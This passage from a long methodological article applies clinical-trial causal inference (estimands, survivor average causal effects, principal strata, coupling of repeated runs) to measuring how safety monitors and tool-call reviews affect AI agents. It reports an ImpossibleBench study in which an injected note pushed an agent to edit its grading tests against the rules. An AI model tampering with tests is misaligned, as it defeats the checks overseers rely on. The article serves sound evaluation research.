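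A better rule defines success as a result that is possible in both arms, such as passing code from a run with no prohibited action. If 50 of the 600 passing runs without the monitor had included a prohibited action, and none with it had, the success rates would be 55% without the monitor and 45% with it. The effect would be −10 points instead of −15. This effect accounts for the harm the monitor prevents, because runs with a prohibited action no longer count as successes.

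Measures of resource use need similar care. Kahan and colleagues give the example of a covid-19 trial in which patients who die spend fewer days on a ventilator, so death looks like a good result. Average token use per run has the same flaw, because a monitor that halts runs early makes the agent look efficient. Dividing the total tokens used across all runs by the number of passing solutions would avoid this.

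### Running the monitor without halts

A hypothetical estimand keeps the original outcome but changes the setting. In the coding example, it would describe the code that would have been produced if the monitor had not halted any runs.

The medical version of this question is how a treatment would affect patients if some intervention prevented death in everyone. This is called a controlled direct effect. No such intervention exists. Ortholand and colleagues point out that in ALS the same process causes both the loss of function and death, so it makes little sense to imagine preventing one while leaving the other unchanged. McGrath and colleagues say that clinical investigators will rarely, if ever, want to know this effect.

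Kahan and colleagues conclude that a hypothetical estimand needs a stated mechanism. Patients who stop taking a drug because it causes headaches could instead have continued with a painkiller, on a lower dose, or despite the pain, and their results might differ in each case. ICH makes a similar point about patients who "do not take additional medication", which might be because it is unavailable or because they don't need it. "If the monitor does not halt the run" is also ambiguous, because the monitor might let a suspicious command through or the agent might never issue one.

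For agents, an evaluator can choose a mechanism that creates the hypothetical setting and run it as a third arm of the experiment. One such mechanism is log-only mode, in which the monitor reads every command and records when it would have halted the run, but lets the run continue. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, keeps dangerous commands from doing real damage.

Suppose the evaluator randomly assigns another 1,000 runs to log-only mode, again half on easy tasks and half on hard ones. All 500 easy runs finish and 420 pass, while 400 hard runs finish and 120 pass. The other 100 hard runs still hit a cap or end in a refusal, since removing halts doesn't make every run finish. If those count as failures, the pass rates of the three arms are:

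| Monitor off | Log-only | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 45% |

The monitor therefore has an effect of −6 points even when it halts nothing, perhaps because its checks slow the agent down. Its halts add another −9, for a composite effect of −15. A later section treats log-only mode as one setting of the monitor's completion component.

Without a log-only arm, the evaluator would have to predict how the halted runs would have ended. A common approach is to treat their scores as missing and fill them in from similar runs that finished. In the coding example, monitored runs that finished passed 84.4% of the time on easy tasks and 46.7% on hard ones. If 500 easy and 400 hard runs would finish without halts, these rates predict

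500 × 0.844 + 400 × 0.467 ≈ 609 passes.

This would put the effect at about +1 point, but the log-only arm shows −6. The prediction is wrong because the halted runs were worse than other runs of the same difficulty. The method is valid only if the evaluator has measured everything that affects both halting and passing. Running the log-only arm removes the need for that assumption.

Log-only mode also has limits. If the sandbox blocks a dangerous command or fakes its result, the agent may write different code than it would have after a real result. If the monitor also sends the agent feedback, researchers must decide whether to continue that feedback in log-only mode. And a log-only result doesn't predict how often an agent will deliver working code in a deployment where halts are on. A developer could deploy a monitor that alerts staff without stopping the agent, so the log-only estimand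 avoids Hernán and colleagues' criticism of hypothetical estimands about treatments that no doctor could provide.

### Outcomes added up while a run lasts

Some outcomes, such as destructive commands, tokens spent or bugs fixed, accumulate during a run. A halted run has a value for each of these up to the moment it stops. ICH's "while on treatment" strategy uses values like these, measured up to the event that interrupts treatment, and is called "while alive" when that event is death.

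Counting every run is the natural choice for some outcomes. If the outcome is the number of destructive commands an agent executes, the monitor's effect should include the commands it prevented. The difference between the arms is then a total effect on a well-defined variable.

An evaluator who wants to measure quality can end up measuring duration instead. For example, an agent might maintain a service for up to three hours and receive a score out of 100 at the end of each hour. The following scores are invented.

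| Task | Monitor | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | On | 80 | halted | halted |
| 2 | Off | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | On | 70 | 64 | 61 |

The monitor never raises a score. On task 1 it makes no difference in the only hour that both runs reach, and on task 2 it lowers the score in the second and third hours. But the average score while a run lasts rises from 65 to 72.5, because the monitor halts task 1 before its scores decline. The total score per task falls from 195 to 137.5, mostly because the task 1 run is shorter.

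Kahan and colleagues describe the same problem in an asthma trial. If patients' breathing gets worse over time and a drug makes more of them stop treatment early, the drug can look helpful because its patients' measurements come from earlier in the trial, on average. Hernán and colleagues go further and argue that "while on treatment" specifies which data to use, but not which effect to estimate. That criticism applies well to averages and final scores, whose meaning changes with the length of the run. It is less persuasive for a count of harmful actions, since preventing later actions is one of the monitor's purposes.

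Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, offer a way to separate quality from duration. Let T(1) and T(0) be how long a unit would last with and without the intervention, and let M be the shorter of the two. Up to M, the outcome exists under both settings, so this is the "guaranteed survival" period. Leaving out the starting score, which is the same under both settings, the estimand compares

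μ(a) = E[w₁Y₁(a) + w₂Y₂(a) + … + w_M Y_M(a)]

for a = 1 and a = 0. Here Yᵣ(a) is the score at hour r, and the weights w determine how much each hour counts. The weights can depend on M, but they are the same for both settings.

The guaranteed period is one hour on task 1 and three hours on task 2. The table compares while-alive effects, which use each run's full length, with effects over the guaranteed period.

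| Summary of each run | While-alive effect | Guaranteed-survival effect |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | +15.5 | −4.5 |
| Average score | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Sum of scores | −57.5 | −7.5 |

All three guaranteed-survival effects are negative, as they should be. The remaining −50 in the sum comes from task 1's extra two hours without the monitor: (60 + 40)/2 tasks = 50. Zhao and colleagues define a second estimand for this "extended survival" period. In medicine it measures the quality of the additional months of life, and here it measures how well the agent was working during the hours that the monitor cut off.

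These estimands include every unit, but the guaranteed period depends on how long the same unit would last under both settings. This makes it a cross-world quantity, like membership of the group behind the SACE. The SACE at a fixed time is a special case of these estimands, with all the weight on that time. To estimate the new effects from a trial, Zhao and colleagues assume, among other things, that treatment never shortens anyone's life. The matching assumption for a monitor is that it never makes a run last longer.

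PLOT, an estimand from Baklicharov and colleagues, avoids this by comparing random pairs of different individuals at the last time both are alive. But the individuals in a pair may differ from each other. Zhao and colleagues construct a two-person example in which treatment changes neither person's outcome while that person's treated and untreated versions are both alive, yet PLOT gives an effect of −20.

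Guaranteed-survival effects also require scores collected throughout the run, a limitation that matters more for coding agents. If the hidden tests make sense only for finished code, there are no earlier scores to compare.

### Randomizing reviews within a run

The experiments described so far assign one setting to a whole run. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomizes at many points within each run. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the software assigns the call to review or direct execution, each with probability 1/2. The run then continues, and the outcome is a score for the whole run. The estimated effect of a review therefore includes anything the review changes later in the run, and no run is excluded for taking a different path.

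A review can change how many points a run reaches, for example by correcting a call that would otherwise have failed and made the agent retry. Comparing runs with many reviews to runs with few would be misleading, because runs in difficulty propose more calls and so receive more reviews. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed calls at the moment of assignment avoids this problem, because every run compared has already reached that point. Selecting runs by whether they later reach a sixth call would reintroduce the bias of comparing only completed runs.

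Sawarni and colleagues define three effects. Two of them are "blips", the effect on the final outcome of a single review given the history h of the run so far:

b(h; π) = E[Y(review now, then follow π) − Y(no review now, then follow π) | history h],

where π is the rule for later reviews.

- In the blip with randomized continuation, later calls still have a one-half chance of review.
- In the blip with no-treatment continuation, no later call gets a review.
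- The policy gain compares a rule applied throughout the run, such as "review every order cancellation", with never reviewing anything.

The policy gain is a total effect. It generally does not equal the sum of the blips, because each review changes which calls come next.

The first blip is the easiest to estimate. Since the probability of review is known, comparing reviewed and unreviewed calls gives an unbiased estimate, and a model that predicts the outcome from the history only makes it more precise. The other two effects are harder to estimate because they concern rules that few runs follow by chance. For example, the probability that a run with ten proposed calls receives no review is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

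Sawarni and colleagues therefore model how the effect of a review depends on features of the history, such as the proposed tool and earlier errors. They then correct each run's outcome by subtracting the estimated effects of its reviews. If a successful run had two reviews, with estimated effects of 0.05 and 0.10, its corrected outcome under "never review" is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The corrected outcome means little for a single run, but the average over all runs estimates the success rate without reviews if the model of the effects is right.

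The evaluation used three benchmarks. τ-bench Retail, which simulates customer service for a shop, provided 2,280 runs for each of two agents, one based on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed the agents' tool calls and could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. For GPT-5 nano, reviews raised task success both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. Among the calls that changed data, the confidence intervals for the effect were above zero for order cancellations and item changes but included zero for payment changes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviewing calls that read data was close to zero, though reviewing account-detail calls helped.

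Sawarni and colleagues also used this benchmark to check the model-based estimates. They ran the GPT-5 nano agent 456 times under each of nine review policies and measured the gain directly. Both methods showed gains for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the model's confidence interval for eight. This agreement supports the model in this setting but doesn't guarantee that the model would work with other agents or tasks.

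ToolSandbox simulates a phone with 33 tools and gives partial credit on each task. Each agent completed 3,096 runs. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call related to time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls that convert a date into a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the study reports 49 groups without correcting for multiple comparisons, so two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if reviews had no effect in any group. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such results in separate trials.

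On ImpossibleBench, the intervention was an attack that encouraged an agent to edit the tests for coding problems, which the rules prohibited. The agent, based on Qwen3.5 Flash, had up to six attempts at each problem, and half of the problems had contradictory tests. After each of the first five failed attempts, it received either the attack note or a neutral one. The outcome was whether the run ended with a detected violation. The analysis excluded 18 of the 1,236 runs because they had no outcome.

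| When the agent received the note | Effect on violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | +3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | +9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| When fewer than 50% of tests passed | +0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| When at least 80%, but not all, passed | +5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The estimates at the first and fifth failures have overlapping intervals, and the difference between them could come from the agent becoming easier to corrupt as it runs out of attempts or from which runs are left. A run ends when the agent succeeds, reports the faulty tests or commits a detected violation, so the runs that reach a fifth failure differ from those that reach a first. Each estimate is still a fair comparison among the runs that reach that failure.

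The averages for groups of calls have a related complication. Sawarni and colleagues average the blips over all calls of a given type that occurred in the experiment:

group average = E[sum of blips over matching calls] / E[number of matching calls].

Both expectations are over runs with randomized reviews, even when the blip assumes no later reviews, so the average depends on how often the experiment reviewed calls. Suppose every run proposes one cancellation, and reviewing it raises success by 4 points. Some runs propose a second cancellation, and reviewing that one raises success by 20 points. Half of the runs propose a second if the first was not reviewed, but only a tenth do if it was.

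| Chance of review in the experiment | Second calls per 100 runs | Average effect per call |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 9.0 points |
| 50% | 30 | 7.7 points |
| 90% | 14 | 6.0 points |

For each kind of call, a review has the same effect in all three rows. Only the mix of calls changes, because reviewing first calls prevents many second calls. A developer who plans to review nearly everything should therefore not expect the average effect from an experiment that reviewed half the calls. The policy gain avoids this particular problem because it compares two complete rules and averages over runs instead of calls.

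## The effect among runs that would complete either way

The survivor average causal effect (SACE) compares outcomes with and without the monitor only among runs that would finish either way. It keeps the original outcome and settings. Effects that count every run cannot isolate how the monitor changes finished code while the monitor can still halt runs.

### Four groups of tasks

A unit's two potential completion values, S(1) and S(0), can form four pairs. Statisticians call a group of units with the same pair a principal stratum. The table lists the four strata with the medical names that Zehavi and Nevo (2021) use in *A matching framework for truncation by death problems* and the number of tasks in each stratum in the coding example.

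| Group | S(1) | S(0) | Score with monitor, Y(1) | Score without, Y(0) | Medical name | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-completers | 1 | 1 | Exists | Exists | Always-survivors | 600 |
| Finish only with the monitor | 1 | 0 | Exists | Undefined | Protected | 0 |
| Finish only without the monitor | 0 | 1 | Undefined | Exists | Harmed | 300 |
| Never-completers | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | Never-survivors | 100 |

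"Protected" and "harmed" refer only to completion. If the monitor halts an agent that is about to delete a database, the task counts as harmed.

Only always-completers have a score under both settings. The SACE is the average difference between their two scores:

SACE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = 1].

In the coding example, the SACE is the loss of 5 percentage points among the 600 tasks that finish either way.

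This average weights a loss of 5.6 points on easy tasks and a loss of 3.3 points on hard ones by their shares of the always-completers (75% and 25%), so a change in those shares can change the SACE. If a looser halting rule let another 150 hard tasks finish, and the monitor lowered their pass rate by the same 3.3 points, the SACE would become −4.7 even though the effect on every other task stayed the same. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a factor that influences only survival can still alter the SACE if something else influences both survival and the outcome.

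### Why the monitor cannot change who belongs

The monitor helps determine whether a run finishes, but it doesn't change the run's pair of potential values, S(1) and S(0). We observe S(1) if the monitor is on and S(0) if it is off. *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* applies the same idea to American counties that the government may designate as too polluted. Each county belongs to a stratum based on how its pollution would respond to the designation, whether or not the county receives it.

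Randomization therefore balances the strata between the two arms, just as it balances easy and hard tasks. If the evaluator could see which tasks were always-completers, estimating the SACE would be an ordinary subgroup analysis. But the evaluator observes only one value of each pair, so each observed group may mix two strata.

| What the evaluator sees | Strata it may contain | Mix in the coding example |
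|---|---|---|
| Monitor off, finished | Always-completers; finish only without | 600 and 300 |
| Monitor off, unfinished | Never-completers; finish only with | 100 and 0 |
| Monitor on, finished | Always-completers; finish only with | 600 and 0 |
| Monitor on, unfinished | Never-completers; finish only without | 100 and 300 |

Rubin uses an invented drug trial to show how badly such mixtures can mislead. 20% of patients live either way, with an average quality of life of 900 if treated and 700 if not. Another 40% live only if treated, with an average of 600, and 20% live only if untreated, with an average of 800. The remaining 20% die either way. Treated survivors average (20 × 900 + 40 × 600)/60 = 700, while untreated survivors average (20 × 700 + 20 × 800)/40 = 750. The drug therefore appears to lower quality of life by 50 points, although it raises quality of life by 200 points among patients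 who live either way.

### From Robins to Rubin

The epidemiologist James Robins introduced effects of this kind in 1986, but doubted how useful they would be. Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020) recount the history in *Conditional Separable Effects*, which proposes the main alternative to the SACE. In the 1990s, Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Rubin developed a related method for experiments in which some people don't take the treatment they are assigned. It estimates the effect among "compliers", who would take the treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise.

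In *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002), Frangakis and Rubin named the approach and argued for it much more strongly than Robins had. They pointed out that the usual ways of adjusting for something that happens after treatment do not estimate causal effects, and proposed comparisons within principal strata as a general solution. Four years later, Rubin argued for applying this solution to outcomes cut off by death.

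The methods for compliers could not be used unchanged because they assume that treatment assignment has no effect on the outcome of anyone whose treatment it does not change. The corresponding assumption for a monitor would be that it has no effect on the code in tasks that finish with or without it. This would set the SACE to zero before the evaluator looked at any data.

### The argument for the SACE

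Supporters can make their case with three premises:

1. A causal effect compares the outcomes of the same units under two settings.
2. Both outcomes must exist.
3. Only always-completers have both outcomes.

The monitor therefore has a defined effect on code quality only among always-completers. Some researchers go further and claim that no other sensible causal effect exists here.

Rubin's requirement that a causal comparison use "a COMMON subset of units" is hard to reject. Comparing completed runs goes wrong because it does not compare the same units under both settings. But the requirement does not determine which two settings to compare.

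An evaluator can relax the requirement that both outcomes exist by assigning a score to unfinished runs, but then the effect depends on that score. The evaluator can also predict the score an unfinished run would have had. *Interpreting Hierarchical Composite Endpoints with Survival and Longitudinal Outcomes* (2026), which deals with ALS trials, notes that for patients who would survive under only one treatment, an additional model has to supply the outcome under the other treatment. Researchers cannot check such a prediction by observing the patient after death. An agent evaluator can observe a score by running the monitor in log-only mode, but that score comes from a third setting, not from one where the monitor halts runs.

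If the evaluator switches the whole monitor on or off and scores only finished code, then by definition only always-completers have both outcomes. This can fail if either condition changes. If the evaluator also collects scores during a run, even a task that the monitor eventually halts has two scores to compare for the period before the halt. And if two versions of the monitor halted exactly the same runs but influenced the code differently, every run that finished under one would also finish under the other. The conditional separable effect relies on this second kind of comparison.

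The argument therefore holds when each run gets a single score at the end and the monitor is either on or off. It shows that the SACE is well defined, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to know it.

### A goal or a tool?

In *Principal Stratification: a Goal or a Tool?* (2011), the computer scientist Judea Pearl found four uses of principal strata in the literature. He accepted their use to classify units by how they respond, to approximate an effect on the whole population, and to study a single stratum that is of real interest, as in survival. He objected to the fourth use, in which researchers consider only effects within strata, even when their question is about something else.

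Pearl's example of the fourth use concerns direct effects. Suppose researchers want to know how a grandfather's income affects a child's education other than through the father's education. An analysis restricted to principal strata could estimate this effect only for families in which the grandfather's income made no difference to the father's education. It would exclude every family in which the income affected the child's education both directly and through the father's education.

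The same mistake is possible with a monitor. A developer might ask how the monitor affects the agent's work other than by halting it. The SACE excludes every task the monitor would halt, although the monitor's feedback may have affected the agent's work on those tasks too. The log-only arm is a better way to answer this question. But if the developer asks whether users whose tasks would finish with or without the monitor will get worse code, always-completers are the right group.

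Pearl complained that researchers seldom explained their interest in one stratum, even where that interest would be legitimate. He recalled only one paper that had, a study of hormone replacement therapy. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011) argued in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification — a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl* that some effects within one stratum are of scientific interest in HIV vaccine trials. A vaccine that fails to prevent an infection might still reduce the amount of virus in the blood, and researchers can study this among people who would become infected with or without the vaccine.

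*Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* gives an example closer to agent runs. Researchers comparing two online therapies might ask which has longer-lasting effects among people who would complete either one. The paper describes this question as clinically relevant but warns that it can be hard to define what counts as completing an online program.

### Nobody can list the members

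Like other critics of the SACE, Stensrud and colleagues object that nobody can observe who the always-survivors are.

However, the evaluator can estimate an average over a group without knowing exactly which tasks belong to it. Under monotonicity, every run that finishes with the monitor on is an always-completer. The evaluator could then conclude that always-completers make up 60% of all tasks and that three-quarters of them are easy. An easy task would have a 90% chance of belonging to the group (450 of 500), and a hard task would have a 30% chance (150 of 500). The evaluator can use these probabilities to describe the group, but not to determine whether a particular hard task belongs to it.

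Membership in the always-completer group also depends on the experiment's conditions. Pearl notes that people who comply with treatment in a study may not comply elsewhere, where the incentives differ. Similarly, a task that finishes with or without the monitor on a budget of two million tokens may not do so on one million. A developer who deploys the monitor with a smaller budget would have a different group of always-completers, and perhaps a different SACE.

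### When only trivial tasks finish

The always-completers may also be few or unusual. Stensrud and colleagues note that if a vaccine works well, the people who would become infected with or without it may be a small and unusual part of the population. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that if the group is very small or does not exist, it becomes unclear how to use the effect in decisions.

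This could happen with a very strict monitor. Suppose it halts all but 50 of the 1,000 tasks, and those 50 are all one-line fixes. The agent passes 48 of them without the monitor and 49 with it. As before, the agent without a monitor finishes 900 tasks and passes 600 of them.

| Measure | Monitor off | Strict monitor | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 90% | 5% | −85 |
| Passes among finished runs | 66.7% | 98% | +31.3 |
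| Passes among always-completers (SACE) | 96% | 98% | +2 |
| Passes among all runs | 60% | 4.9% | −55.1 |

The SACE correctly shows that the monitor slightly improves the code for one-line fixes, and it corrects the misleading 31-point gain among finished runs. But it covers only 5% of the tasks and excludes the 850 that the monitor stops from finishing. An evaluator who reports the SACE should also report the size and makeup of the group it covers and the effect on completion.

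Small groups also make estimates imprecise. An arm of 1,000 monitored runs would contain only about 50 always-completers, and the standard error of their pass rate would be about 2 points, as large as the effect. If the monitor halted every run, there would be no always-completers and the SACE would be undefined, not zero.

A developer also cannot rank monitors by their SACEs, because each SACE can cover different tasks. The strict monitor's +2 is an average over 50 trivial tasks, while the original monitor's −5 is an average over 600 more varied ones. The original monitor might also improve the code for one-line fixes by 2 points. A fair comparison would need tasks that finish under all three settings: no monitor, the original monitor and the strict one.

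The group can also change within one experiment if the evaluator scores runs at several times, a concern that *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) raises for medical studies. Suppose 900 tasks would still be running after one hour under either setting, but only 600 of them after three. The monitor lowers the score by 2 points on those 600 at both times, and by 11 points on the other 300 after one hour. The SACE is then −5 after one hour and −2 after three, only because the worst-affected tasks have left the group. Following the same 600 tasks throughout would avoid this and give −2 both times.

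### Decisions that affect every task

Zhao and colleagues say use of the SACE is limited partly because it applies to only one subgroup, while decisions concern everyone. They also raise the ethical concern that a treatment recommended because it helps always-survivors could be useless or harmful to everyone else.

Rubin considers the SACE together with the effect on survival. In his invented trial, treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% and improves quality of life among always-survivors, so he concludes that it is preferable. If the four groups were equal in size, which would make overall survival the same either way, he would still prefer treatment. He uses this case to show that scoring death as zero can hide the benefit, because the average effect would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0)/4 = 0.

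But Rubin's preference in the second case treats the lives saved and the lives lost as a tie, which is as much a value judgment as scoring death as zero. Treatment would save a quarter of the patients, who would live with a quality of life of 600, and kill another quarter, who would otherwise have lived with a quality of life of 800.

For pass rates, it is possible to calculate exactly how much the SACE contributes to the effect on all runs. If an unfinished run counts as a failure, then

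effect on all runs = p(both) × SACE + p(only on) × q(only on) − p(only off) × q(only off).

Here p is each group's share of all tasks, and q is its pass rate under the one setting in which it finishes. In the coding example, the first term is the 3 points lost to worse code, and the last term is the 12 points lost to halts. A developer who cares only about working code can use the total and doesn't need the SACE.

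Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, build the SACE's subgroup into the decision itself. They consider rules that decide whom to treat from characteristics known in advance, such as a patient's age or a task's size. They judge each rule by two quantities:

- The survivor average utility is the average outcome among always-survivors under the rule.
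- The protected survival rate is the share of people who need the treatment to survive and who do survive under the rule.

Maximizing utility alone could select a rule that produces good outcomes for always-survivors but lets other people die. Huang and Jiang therefore look for the highest utility among rules whose protected survival rate at least matches that of a chosen benchmark rule.

Suppose a tool compresses an agent's history. It never stops a run from finishing, and it lets some runs finish that would otherwise run out of budget, but it can make the code the agent writes worse.

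| Tasks | Finish either way | Finish only with the tool | Always-completers' pass rate without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 small | 450 | 20 | 90% | 80% |
| 500 large | 150 | 200 | 50% | 46% |

Let the benchmark be to use the tool on a random 80% of tasks.

| Rule | Survivor average utility | Protected survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the tool | 80% | 0% |
| Always use the tool | 71.5% | 100% |
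| Benchmark: 80% of all tasks | 73.2% | 80% |
| 88% of large tasks and no small ones | 79.1% | 80% |

A developer who looked only at always-completers would never use the tool and would lose all 220 tasks that need it. The last rule rescues as many of those tasks as the benchmark does, while losing far fewer passes among always-completers. Using the tool on every large task would lose 6 of those passes and rescue 200 tasks, while using it on every small task would lose 45 passes and rescue 20 tasks. Huang and Jiang's solution also ranks cases by the ratio of these two effects.

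In a real study, the always-completers' pass rate with the tool would be known only within a range, because the runs that finish with the tool also include rescued tasks. Huang and Jiang therefore choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss of utility compared with the benchmark. They assume monotonicity, which in this case means that the tool never prevents a run from finishing.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the SACE ignores everyone outside one group, and a developer can follow the rule without knowing which stratum a task belongs to. But the constraint counts rescued tasks regardless of their quality, so it would be the same whether all 200 rescued large tasks passed the hidden tests or none did. A different benchmark can also lead to a different rule. For a monitor, a higher completion rate is not always better, because some runs should be halted. A developer would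 need to add a limit on harmful actions or count only the completion of safe runs.

### Two settings that cannot both occur

The event S(1) = S(0) = 1 means that a unit would complete both with the monitor and without it. This makes the SACE a cross-world quantity, since the two settings cannot both occur in the same run. Unlike the average effect on completion, the SACE depends on how S(1) and S(0) pair up within units, because the pairing determines which units are in the group.

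Even an unlimited number of runs would not show which ones would complete either way. If the completion rates are 90% and 60%, the always-completers make up at least 50% of tasks, because the sum of the rates exceeds 100% by 50 points, and at most 60%, the lower of the two rates. Narrowing this range requires assumptions such as monotonicity, and Stensrud and colleagues object that no real experiment could prove those assumptions false.

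That objection applies to estimating the SACE more than to defining it. Pearl thought that researchers should settle what an effect means before discussing how to estimate it. Zehavi and Nevo accept that the assumptions are untestable, so they check how much the estimate changes when those assumptions fail.

Dawid and Didelez (2012) raise a more basic objection in *Imagine a Can Opener*. They argue that principal strata are meaningful only in rare cases of strong functional dependence, roughly, where the unit and the setting together fix the result. This condition is doubtful for patients and harder to defend for agents, because the same agent may finish a task on one attempt and not on the next. Whether such a task "would finish without the monitor" has no single answer until the evaluator specifies how to pair runs with the monitor and runs without it.

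## What makes two runs the same run

An evaluator can run an agent on the same task as many times as the budget allows, whereas a patient who dies after taking a drug cannot then try the placebo. To define the survivor average causal effect (SACE) for agents, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a unit and which unmonitored run to compare with a given monitored one. These decisions can change the effect calculated from the same data.

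### How much repeated runs differ

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, gave 12 models three attempts at each of 73 tasks. In 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%), some attempts succeeded and others failed. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. One agent solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the issues at least once and 15.5% every time, so the result varied between attempts for 37.4% of them.

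Scores still varied at temperature zero, a setting that has the model always choose its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). In one case, two runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

Repeated runs can vary in whether they finish, even when the runs that do finish give stable results. *ARIA* (2026), a system that tests car infotainment software, repeated six test scenarios five times each. Most of the variation was in whether a run reached a verdict, rather than in what the verdict was.

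### Three ways to pair runs

A coupling is a rule that pairs a monitored run with an unmonitored one. Each coupling has a different natural unit.

| Coupling | What the two runs share | Unit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | The task | A task | How do two fresh attempts compare? |
| Shared seed | The task and the random numbers used to choose tokens | A task with a seed | How would this attempt have gone with the same luck? |
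| Branching | Everything up to a saved state | A saved state | How would this run continue from here? |

As García Meixide and Ríos Insua note for survival, the separate rates in the two arms do not reveal how the results pair up. On hard tasks in the coding example, 80% of runs finish without the monitor and 30% with it. All of these pairings fit those rates:

| Pairing on hard tasks | Both finish | Only without the monitor | Only with it | Neither |
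|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap as large as possible | 30% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 24% | 56% | 6% | 14% |
| Overlap as small as possible | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0% |

When the two runs in a pair are independent, only the monitored run finishes in 6% of pairs, even if all the monitor can do is halt runs. In those pairs, the unmonitored run happened to hit a cap or end in a refusal. Independent runs can therefore violate monotonicity even if the monitor never helps a run finish.

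The same ambiguity affects counts of tasks that an intervention seems to break. In the review of skill evaluations, Zhang considers two arms that each succeed half the time on a task. The chance of seeing a success without the intervention and a failure with it could be 0%, 25% or 50%, depending on how the runs are coupled. Repeating the experiment makes the estimate for one coupling more precise but doesn't show how many tasks the intervention harms.

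### The SACE for independent runs

For a task x, let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the probabilities that a run completes with and without the monitor. Let m₁(x) and m₀(x) be the mean outcomes among completed runs. If the two runs are independent given the task, the SACE follows in three steps:

1. The probability that both runs finish is p₁(x)p₀(x).
2. How one run ends carries no information about the other run's code. Among pairs where both finish, the mean outcomes are therefore still m₁(x) and m₀(x).
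3. Averaging over tasks, with each task weighted by the probability that both runs finish, gives

SACE = E[p₁(x)p₀(x)(m₁(x) − m₀(x))] / E[p₁(x)p₀(x)].

Medical researchers have to assume the second step. *Analysis of Broken Randomized Experiments by Principal Stratification* (2024) calls this assumption "explainable nonrandom survival", which means that among patients who survive under one treatment, the outcome under that treatment does not depend on whether they would survive under the other. For agents, running the two arms independently makes the assumption true by design, as long as x is the task itself and not just a category such as "hard".

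An evaluator can estimate this SACE by running every task in both arms. One run per arm is enough in principle, because the evaluator can see in which pairs both runs finish. More runs add precision, because the evaluator can compare every monitored run of a task with every unmonitored run of it. Suppose 3 of 4 monitored runs finish and 2 pass, while all 4 unmonitored runs finish and 3 pass. Both runs finish in 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. Across those pairs, monitored passes minus unmonitored passes total 2 × 4 − 3 × 3 = −1. If every task has the same number of runs, the evaluator adds up these differences over all tasks and divides by the total number of pairs in which both runs finish.

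The coding example recorded only each task's difficulty, so suppose that all tasks of one difficulty are alike:

| Tasks | p₁ | p₀ | Both finish | m₁ | m₀ | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 100% | 90% | 84.4% | 90% | −5.6 |
| Hard | 30% | 80% | 24% | 46.7% | 37.5% | +9.2 |

Easy and hard tasks are equally common, so

SACE = (0.90 × (−5.6) + 0.24 × 9.2) / (0.90 + 0.24) ≈ −2.5 points.

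The earlier answer of −5 points came from the same observed counts, but it assumed that each task has one fixed result under each setting, so all the variation among hard tasks was between tasks. The new answer assumes that hard tasks are interchangeable and that all the variation is between attempts.

The two answers differ most on hard tasks. If results are fixed, we compare the 150 hard tasks that finish under the monitor with the same tasks run without it, and their pass rate is 3.3 points lower with the monitor. If tasks are interchangeable, we compare the monitored attempts that finish with typical finished attempts without the monitor, which include the confused ones that the monitor would have halted. The pass rate is then 9.2 points higher with the monitor.

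Repeated runs can partly settle which assumption is right. If every task has a fixed result, repeating a task will always give the same ending, and applying the formula task by task gives −5. If hard tasks are interchangeable, the same calculation gives −2.5. Real tasks probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

But repeating runs does not determine the coupling. Even if hard tasks are interchangeable, two attempts that share the same randomness could pair up exactly as in the earlier table of hidden groups, and the SACE would again be −5. Both numbers would then be correct, but they would answer different questions. The −2.5 is the average difference between two fresh attempts at the same task, one with the monitor and one without, when both happen to finish. This is relevant to a user choosing between the two versions of the agent. A developer who wants to know whether the monitor's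 checks interfere with the agent's work needs the −5, which is the monitor's average effect on the code within a given attempt.

### Selection within a task

Comparing runs of the same task removes differences between tasks, but not differences between lucky and unlucky attempts. Zhang analyzes this problem for skills, which are stored instructions that an agent can look up. Some studies run each task with and without access to skills, then keep only the pairs in which the agent looked up a skill when it had access.

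Let R = 1 if it did, and let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the average outcomes on task x with and without access. The paired difference then has three parts:

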